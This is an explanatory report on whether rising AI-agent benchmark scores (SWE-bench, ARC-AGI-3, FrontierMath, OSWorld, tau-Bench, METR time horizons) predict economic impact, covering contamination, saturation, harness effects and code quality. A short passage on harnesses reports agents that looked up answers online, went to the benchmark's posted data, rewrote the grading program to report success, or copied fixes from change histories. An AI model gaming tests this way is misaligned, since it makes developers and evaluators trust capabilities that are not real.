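# Benchmark trends as evidence for the near-term economic impact of AI agents

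## The argument from rising scores to economic effects

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a web browser or a desktop. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores have risen quickly. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that the best systems went from 40% to more than 80% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on repairing real faults in open-source software. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* describes gains during 2025 across language, reasoning, coding and mathematics.

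Many people take these gains as a sign that AI will soon do a large share of paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper on OpenAI's benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, gives one of the clearest statements of this reasoning. It argues that adoption rates and GDP growth are "lagging indicators" because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Anyone who waits for the statistics will therefore learn of the change late, whereas researchers can test a model's ability now.

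Benchmark scores do not directly measure economic output, and forecasts of AI's effect on output differ enormously. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites two. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add roughly 0.9–1.6% to GDP over a decade. In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that it could enable growth of 10–20% a year.

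### The basic terms

Every benchmark has a phenomenon it is meant to measure, a task that stands in for that phenomenon, and a metric. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, illustrates this with GSM8K. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

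An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, or scaffold, which is the software that supplies the model with tools, instructions, memory and a limit on time or cost. In a harness such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a model can read code, edit a file, run the tests and try again if they fail. An agent's benchmark score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

A *verifiable task* is one whose result somebody can check quickly and mechanically. Fixing a bug is verifiable if a test suite can check the fix, but judging whether a market study is thorough enough is not.

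A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, took a long time to saturate but now has, according to *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated. A benchmark is *contaminated* when its tasks or answers appear in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. The risk is common, since 38.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

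*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Calculator-free mathematics exams use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high mark on one is poor evidence that a model can handle large numbers. In Bean and colleagues' review of work up to 2024, only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome outside the test. A customer-service benchmark has predictive validity if the agents that score higher on it also settle more of a company's real complaints.

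Evidence that benchmark scores predict economic outcomes is harder to find. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of which stand in for paid or agentic work. Using factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores, Zhu found no separate "economic" ability. Yet several factors together predicted a model's score on an economic benchmark slightly better than a single general index did, at least in the best-fitting statistical models. Zhu was predicting one benchmark from others, however, and left economic outcomes out of scope.

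### Six premises

The argument from rising scores to economic effects depends on at least six premises. Each can be partly true, and a partly true premise will usually reduce or delay the effect without eliminating it.

1. *Scores rise because ability rises.* The best support for this is that tests of quite different things move together. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs (1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order), and of 0.68 even between pairs from different categories. The premise is false where contamination lifts the scores, or where developers chase high scores while the underlying ability lags, a practice that goes by the name of "benchmaxxing" in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). Changes outside the model also count. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval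 by 5 percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its own files. Anyone who uses the same prompt gets that gain, but the model had not improved.

2. *The trend will continue.* It will not if the things that drive it run short, such as computing power, training data or the money for both. Longer thinking time is one such driver, and Epoch AI notes that experiments with it tend to show logarithmic gains at best, which means that each equal step up in score multiplies the cost. Extrapolation can also err on the low side, if AI systems take over much of AI research and progress speeds up. A line that goes flat proves little by itself. The test may have saturated, or its top models may have bunched together well below the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation and which a new kind of model can end.

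3. *The ability carries over to work outside the test.* GDPval gives the full context of each task in the prompt. It leaves out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, on proprietary software or on talking to other people, and a good deal of office work depends on all of these. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index (a test made from freelance projects) and a third benchmark of professional tasks. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but they do not think high scores would imply the automation of whole jobs. The premise is false if systems that lead the tests fall short on ordinary assignments, and there is a recent sign of this. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organisation tried six models on its own work tasks in November 2026, and none met its standard for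 an employee, including the two that lead its index of general ability. One employer's standard is a small sample, but it bears directly on the premise in a way that another benchmark score would not.

4. *The work is reliable and cheap enough to use.* An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times running in only about 42% of cases (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), as Anthropic points out, provided that one failure does not make another more likely. Somebody also has to find the failures. The experts who graded GDPval needed more than an hour, on average, for each comparison of finished work. For any task where the agent's fee, the checking and the repair of bad results together cost more than doing the job by hand, this premise is false, however high the average score.

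5. *Firms adopt it.* Secrecy, legal duties, old software or plain habit may keep agents away from tasks that they could do. Wan and colleagues simulated workers who use a chatbot and estimated from this which tasks current models could speed up substantially. For 79% of those tasks, actual use of Claude was low. Apart from limits inherent in a chatbot, such as having no hands, the main obstacles in the simulations were privacy and proprietary systems. Slow adoption would explain the low use, but so would generous estimates, since a language model played the worker, and the usage figures cover a single company's product. Delay alone is enough to defeat a claim about the near term: if firms take twenty years to reorganise, the premise may be true and the forecast still wrong.

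6. *Faster tasks raise output.* They do so only if the task was holding production back and if people put the saved time to some use that a customer values. Where a slower step before or after the task sets the pace, the work simply waits there instead.

### Three meanings of "economic impact"

In its narrowest sense, "economic impact" means the time a worker saves on a task by using AI. It can also mean how much a firm produces or sells, and with how many staff. In its widest sense, it means productivity or employment across an economy, which statisticians track through the number of people in work, output per hour, or total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital).

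Suppose an analyst spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing reports, and an agent halves that time. The agent saves 50% of the time spent on the task but only 12.5% of the week. The firm's gain depends on how the analyst uses the five free hours and on whether report-writing was the bottleneck. If every report then waits a week for a partner's signature, the firm delivers no more reports than before. If the firm does deliver more but takes the extra clients from a rival, its output rises, the rival's falls, and national output hardly changes. If the firm instead keeps its output steady and employs fewer analysts, its productivity rises, and the effect on national employment depends on whether the displaced analysts find new jobs.

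Likewise, flat national productivity does not show that agents save no time, because the savings may be too recent, or too concentrated in a few occupations, to be visible in the total.

In an experiment with more than 500 professionals, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) found that each year of progress in the models cut the time to complete a task by about 8%. Merali also estimates that further progress could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade, but this figure is a projection that comes from putting the measured time savings into a model of economic growth and assuming that AI stays cheap to run.

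Distinguishing the meanings also resolves part of an apparent conflict in the evidence. Wan and colleagues describe several small-scale studies that find meaningful productivity gains, a few that find none, and national figures that show a fairly muted effect. The small studies do disagree with one another, but large savings on some tasks are compatible with a muted national effect. Wan and colleagues also write that the time savings they estimate do not guarantee higher labour productivity or job losses.

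### Reliance and distrust

It is reasonable to rely on benchmark trends because they are available earlier than any other evidence. A researcher can score a model as soon as it is released, sometimes at little cost. Wan and colleagues put the cost of producing their test questions at under $1,000, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's. Results can be compared across developers and years, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that still works after individual tests have saturated. So far, models have also become more useful as scores have risen. Newer models saved the professionals in Merali's study more time than older ones did, and coding agents became practical tools during the same years that coding scores rose sharply.

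Another reason to distrust the trends is that test-makers select tasks that are easy to score. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) maps 43 agent benchmarks onto US occupations. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, gets 1.4% of the examples. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "methodological convenience", above all a preference for results that are easy to verify. If developers also train agents most heavily on verifiable tasks, agents will probably improve fastest on the kinds of work that benchmarks cover, and the trend will overstate their progress on other work.

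Much of this disagreement is about how far a benchmark score generalizes beyond the tasks tested. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two of its staff members debated the question. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, argued that, barring outright cheating, it is safe to infer that a model that solves a benchmark will solve very similar tasks, but that people go wrong when they expect more. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, replied that it is very hard to say what counts as similar. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would handle questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than the world saw when models were scoring around 50%. He suspects that real work has a complexity that test-makers cannot capture in a benchmark.

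*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases of systems that did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. Some of the systems are old, and one, a hospital model that warns of sepsis, has little in common with a language-model agent. The cases show that gaps between measured and actual performance occur, but not how large they are for the agents of 2026.

### Questions that benchmarks can help answer

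In August 2026, Epoch AI published nine questions that show where better tests could strengthen or weaken the argument. One is why benchmark scores correlate. A general ability, somewhat like IQ in humans, may underlie them, or AI companies may be buying training data for every domain at once. The answer matters for forecasting because a general ability should extend to jobs that nobody has tested, while separately trained skills may not.

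Three more questions concern how well test results carry over to work. The first is whether AI can do a whole job, including its messy and open-ended parts. Epoch AI's polling suggests that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. The second is whether AI is improving in the areas where a large economic effect seems likely, such as operating a computer. The third is how well reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, generalises to tasks unlike those in training, especially tasks that are hard to verify.

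The other five are mainly about whether progress continues and how far it can go. Epoch AI asks whether AI can do AI research, whether it can learn from repeated attempts at a task, what it gains from longer thinking, and whether it can produce new ideas. It also asks whether the gap between leading and trailing models is the same across domains, since a small gap would make it harder for the leaders to earn back what they spend on data centres.

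All nine questions are about what AI systems can do, with adoption and output included only as possible consequences. Epoch AI does raise the possibility that an extra point on the ECI might translate into revenue. If so, the index would predict one economic outcome, presumably the income of AI developers, which is different from the output of their customers.

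## Tests of coding, reasoning and tool use

Much of the evidence for rapid progress comes from coding benchmarks, because a computer can grade an agent's code by running it. Benchmarks of reasoning and tool use are mostly graded automatically too. In all three areas, scores rose so fast in 2025 and 2026 that agents neared the maximum score on several tests within months of those tests becoming standard. It is harder to tell how much the agents' ability improved, partly because of what each task requires.

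### One coding task, step by step

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real faults from 12 open-source projects written in Python. One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's rule for which characters a username may contain also accepted names with a line break at the end. Someone noticed this and described it in an *issue*, a public report to the project. A contributor then submitted a fix as a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, and the project's *maintainers*, who decide what goes into it, accepted the change.

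SWE-bench turns this history into a test by restoring the *repository*, the project's store of code, to its state before the fix. An agent receives the old repository and the text of the issue, searches the files for the rule, and writes a *patch*, a list of lines to remove and add. The human fix changed only two places, replacing the symbol `$`, which allows a final line break, with `\Z`, which does not.

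The harness then applies the agent's patch and runs two sets of tests, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. For the Django task, such a test could submit a username that ends in a line break and check that the program rejects it. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The agent can't see either set, and it gets credit for the task only if every test passes.

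### From 2% to more than 95%

When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-bench in 2023, the best model they tried, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the tasks. Some tasks were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI therefore had engineers review 1,699 of them, three to each task, and in August 2024 it published the 500 that passed their review as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this subset rose rapidly at first and then more slowly, taking six months to go from 74.9% to 80.9%. The subset had saturated by June 2026, when R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's own figures of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5.

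OpenAI had already stopped reporting its scores on the subset in February and had recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as more difficult than the original. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 in the post *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports that the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

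### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI gave two reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. The first was that flaws in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the issue describes only one of the three faults that the original pull request fixed, but the tests check all three.

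Those flawed tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the whole subset, which is more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Errors of this kind should limit scores. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out that about 6.5% of the questions on MMLU, a general-knowledge test that was once the most cited of all, contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% without cheating. By the same reasoning, an agent should struggle to get far above 84% on SWE-bench Verified. Yet Claude Mythos 5 reached 95.5%, so it must have passed about 60 of the tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered flawed. Either the engineers underestimated what a good guess can achieve, or the model had information that the issue does not contain.

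OpenAI's second reason supports the latter explanation for at least some tasks. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and developers train models on public code. After GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, the company's researchers read the model's written reasoning. In one case the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not specify, and the model recalled that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce both the issue and the patch when given only a task's identification number.

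This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. Comparing results on old and new tasks comes closer to measuring that effect. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, describes an early example in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. It regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published later.

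ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known security holes into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name, released in September 2026, scored 100% on the test but only 39.0% on a version that OpenAI built from holes of the preceding three months. The newer holes may be harder to exploit, so contamination need not explain the whole gap. Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain the improvement on the newer version from 5.5%, the score of the predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, to 39.0%.

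SWE-Bench Pro had similar faults to the test it replaced. In OpenAI's July review, AI agents judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers put the share at 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit on the forum LessWrong, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some of the faults OpenAI found inflate scores, because tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied fixes from the projects' own change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

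With flaws on this scale, a gap of a few points between two models near the top of either test means very little. The known flaws can't easily explain a climb from 23% to 80%, because most of them were there from the start and also lowered the early scores. Contamination is the exception, because it can increase with each new model.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a sound test suite checks only what a program does. Maintainers also care whether others can read the code, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether it changes things it should have left alone. The most direct evidence on these points is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

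METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (second half of 2025), and nearly all had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch, and they either accepted it or requested changes and gave a reason.

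Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Patches that failed the automated tests counted as rejected.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench score, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style, but in others the patch broke other code or did not solve the issue. Even when METR counted every patch that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptance, the models scored only about half as high as they did on the automated tests.

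The agents were at an important disadvantage in the comparison because they had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually reads the maintainer's comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the problems and does not interpret the gap as a fixed limit on ability. The comparison also favored the agents in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which a real contributor would often have to supply. The study includes no model from 2026.

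A forecast depends heavily on whether the gap between benchmark scores and acceptance rates is growing. If the gap is constant, useful agents arrive later than the scores suggest but improve at the same rate. METR found that the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When it left out GPT-5, the one model that had not held the record on the benchmark, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the evidence for a growing gap is too uncertain to base a forecast on.

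Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has since built a benchmark on the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers wrote from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any requirement the maintainer considers essential. Other patches earn points on a weighted list of criteria that includes readability and style.

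One FrontierCode task asks the agent to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for only the first line of a long warning and wrote the other lines directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly now, but if somebody later changes where warnings go, only the first line will go to the new place. This kind of fault makes software expensive to maintain, and an ordinary test would not detect it.

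When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score, 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. The same model scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but code quality explains only part of the difference because FrontierCode's tasks are also harder in other ways. FrontierCode scores have begun to rise too. On version 1.1, which gives zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*), OpenAI reported 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An extra instruction to write "clean, mergeable code" helped Astra, which is evidence for METR's view that part of the problem is what people ask the agents to do.

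### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

Unlike coding tests, which cover a familiar activity with an enormous written record, ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn something new without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 as a set of small turn-based games. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to try actions, watch what changes, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. About 500 members of the public played the games beforehand, and people were able to solve all of them. The test also measures how efficiently an agent learns, by comparing the number of actions it takes on each level with the median for the people who finished that level.

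The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to zero. In spring 2026, ARC Prize measured 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 (ddxgz, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That run used a special setup for OpenAI's models, as Faisal also stresses in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The model scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

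The two setups differ in what the model retains between moves. With the standard harness, it retains only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses, and the table shows its results alongside those of other OpenAI models.

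| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness affected GPT-6 Astra's scores more than reasoning effort did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six levels of reasoning effort, which range from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. At the highest effort, the adapter also reduced the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $17,000, presumably because the model did not have to repeat its reasoning after every move.

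OpenAI had argued for such a setup before. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 when it ran Sol with retained reasoning, and ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific features to keep the comparison fair. Both positions are reasonable. A company that buys access to a model can use the provider's memory features, so the adapter's score is closer to the performance it will get. Measuring a trend requires constant conditions, which the standard harness provides.

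Comparing scores from runs with retained reasoning to standard scores exaggerates progress. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists its 99.9%, from a run with retained reasoning, next to GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score of 7.8%. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two successive models. Scores on the standard harness alone rose from under 1% to 70% within the year.

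The gain in efficiency may matter more for work than the score. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Every workplace has unwritten rules, and an agent that could discover them in a few attempts would need less preparation. But the games always respond in the same way to the same action, and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize itself warns that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks and to perform best where answers can be verified.

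### Mathematics and the value of a checkable answer

Mathematics is the clearest example of a field with verifiable answers. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult original problems, and its hardest part, Tier 4, is close to saturation. In OpenAI's own runs, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for their systems on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's July article *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

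These gains have carried over to mathematical research. For more than a decade, the best known result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped to prove a bound of 186. The model also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. These were open research problems rather than test questions, so the model could not have memorized the answers.

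Formal software verification, in which a person or a model proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, has followed a similar pattern. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing faults it found. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, had once taken 20 person-years.

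When a program can check a model's answers, as with formal proofs, a developer can reward the model during training for every correct result without paying an expert to judge it. During use, the model can make many attempts while the program discards the failures. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts will produce at least one success with a probability of 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. The customer receives only a proof that works, and can trust it without trusting the model because a proof checker has examined every step. Someone who commissions a market study has no such filter and would have to read 500 studies to find the good one.

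Proof checkers are stricter than the test suites of SWE-bench, which try a program on a limited number of cases. But a proof covers only the statement that someone chose to prove, so a library proven free of a certain class of memory errors can still do the wrong thing for its users. Mathematics and verification therefore support the claim that benchmark gains can become useful results, but under unusually good conditions that most office work does not offer.

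### Acting, observing and correcting

Outside mathematics, an agent often gets its feedback from the tools it uses. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop. The model reads its instructions, reasons about them and calls a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. The harness runs the call and adds the result, including any error message, to what the model reads next. The model then revises its plan and acts again, until it considers the job done or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

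The loop lets an agent correct mistakes that would ruin a single written answer. If an agent misspells the name of a function while editing code, running the program produces an error message that identifies the function and the line, so the agent can correct the spelling and run the program again. This works only if the mistake becomes visible and the action is reversible. An agent that enters a wrong but plausible price in a spreadsheet gets no error message, and one that emails the wrong customer can't take the email back once it learns of the mistake.

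OSWorld 2.0 tests this kind of work on a desktop computer, where the agent looks at the screen and operates the programs. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so 72.6% is not the share of tasks that Astra completed. OpenAI used a subset of tasks that run without an internet connection, and it simulated the delays. For many purposes, nearly halving the time matters more than gaining seven points, but OpenAI gives no human working time, so the result does not show whether an employee would have been faster.

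Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks that they do by typing commands. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on version 2.1 in June 2026, according to R&D World. Three months later, GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI's table for version 4.0 with 57.9%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 55.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 37.3%. Version 4.0 is a different test, so a chart that joined the two top scores would show a decline that never happened. Within version 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored more than 20 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

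### What the harness changes and what the logs reveal

A harness can affect scores in ways other than memory. A missing tool, a short time limit or contradictory instructions can make a capable model fail. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failures, and found that supplying a missing tool often raised performance by more than 10%. Grading can also affect scores, as when METR discovered a scoring fault that had led it to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

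A harness can also inflate scores. Agents with web access have found the answers to security puzzles on blogs, and others have gone directly to the page where the benchmark's makers had posted the data. Some agents have rewritten the grading program to report success. Harness faults also distort tests built from freelance projects.

CAIS tests every model on SWE-Bench Pro with the same simple harness, which gives the agent a command line and no special tools. This makes the ranking easier to interpret, but it can put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to work with different tools. Developers' tables often mix harnesses. In R&D World's list, for example, GPT-5.5's result on Terminal-Bench comes from OpenAI's own Codex harness. Neither approach measures a model's "true" ability, so the reliability of a trend depends on a record of which harness produced each result.

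To find out why an agent succeeded or failed, somebody has to read its *log*, the record of everything it read, thought and did. Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated this on the airline part of τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and must follow the airline's written policy. The researchers ran 13 models and counted a task as reliably solved only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. On average, the models reliably solved 20.8% of the tasks.

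From the logs, the researchers found that the test itself was faulty in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine of them, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average rose to 40.0%. Part of this rise comes from the method, because the researchers began their search with tasks that almost every agent had failed, and removing such tasks always raises the average. But they checked each task by hand, and an agent should not lose marks for following the policy correctly.

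A single run can involve thousands of steps, so researchers use language models to do most of the log reading, and those models can misjudge the logs. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognising one kind of behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly for thousands of steps, and that people can check a sample of the models' judgements.

The method also uncovers faults that don't show up in agents' scores. Some of the simulated customers in τ-Bench argue, as real ones do, for refunds or upgrades that the airline's policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both older models, had roughly the same score on the corrected tasks, but the simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often.

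## Measuring ability by the length of tasks

Percentage scores from different tests, such as the two versions of Terminal-Bench, cannot be compared on one chart. METR, the group that had maintainers judge AI-written patches, instead places tasks of every difficulty on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. A model's *time horizon* is the task length on this scale at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's graph of these horizons against model release dates has become standard evidence for the claim that agents are improving exponentially. Because employers also buy work by the hour, readers can easily take the graph for a measure of how much labour agents can replace.

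### From timed humans to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It uses 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trades on past data run 30 times faster.

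The researchers then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so a single slow worker raises it less than they would raise an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human time.

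Next, each agent attempted every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. The last step was to fit a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the values of h and β that make the agent's record of successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The researchers gave less weight to closely related tasks so that a large group of them would not dominate the result.

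Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts at half-hour tasks, 70% at one-hour tasks, 30% at four-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks, with the same number of attempts at each length. The best-fitting curve has h = 2 hours and β ≈ 1.06, using natural logarithms. It predicts 81%, 68%, 32% and 19%, close to the observed rates. The agent never tried a two-hour task, so its 50% horizon comes entirely from the curve. At the 80% horizon, p is 0.8, so the expression inside σ must equal log 4, or about 1.39. This gives t = 2 hours × e^(−1.39/1.06), or about 32 minutes.

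Real agents show a similar ratio. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results, explains why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks suit the agent, and a user who can learn this from experience is better off than one who faces even odds on every task.

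### Three releases and their tasks

When the paper appeared in March 2025, the best public models had horizons of about an hour. A later version covers models from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. o3 was clearly above the line, an early sign that growth might have sped up since 2024.

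In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had to keep its old estimates for the models before GPT-4. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days.

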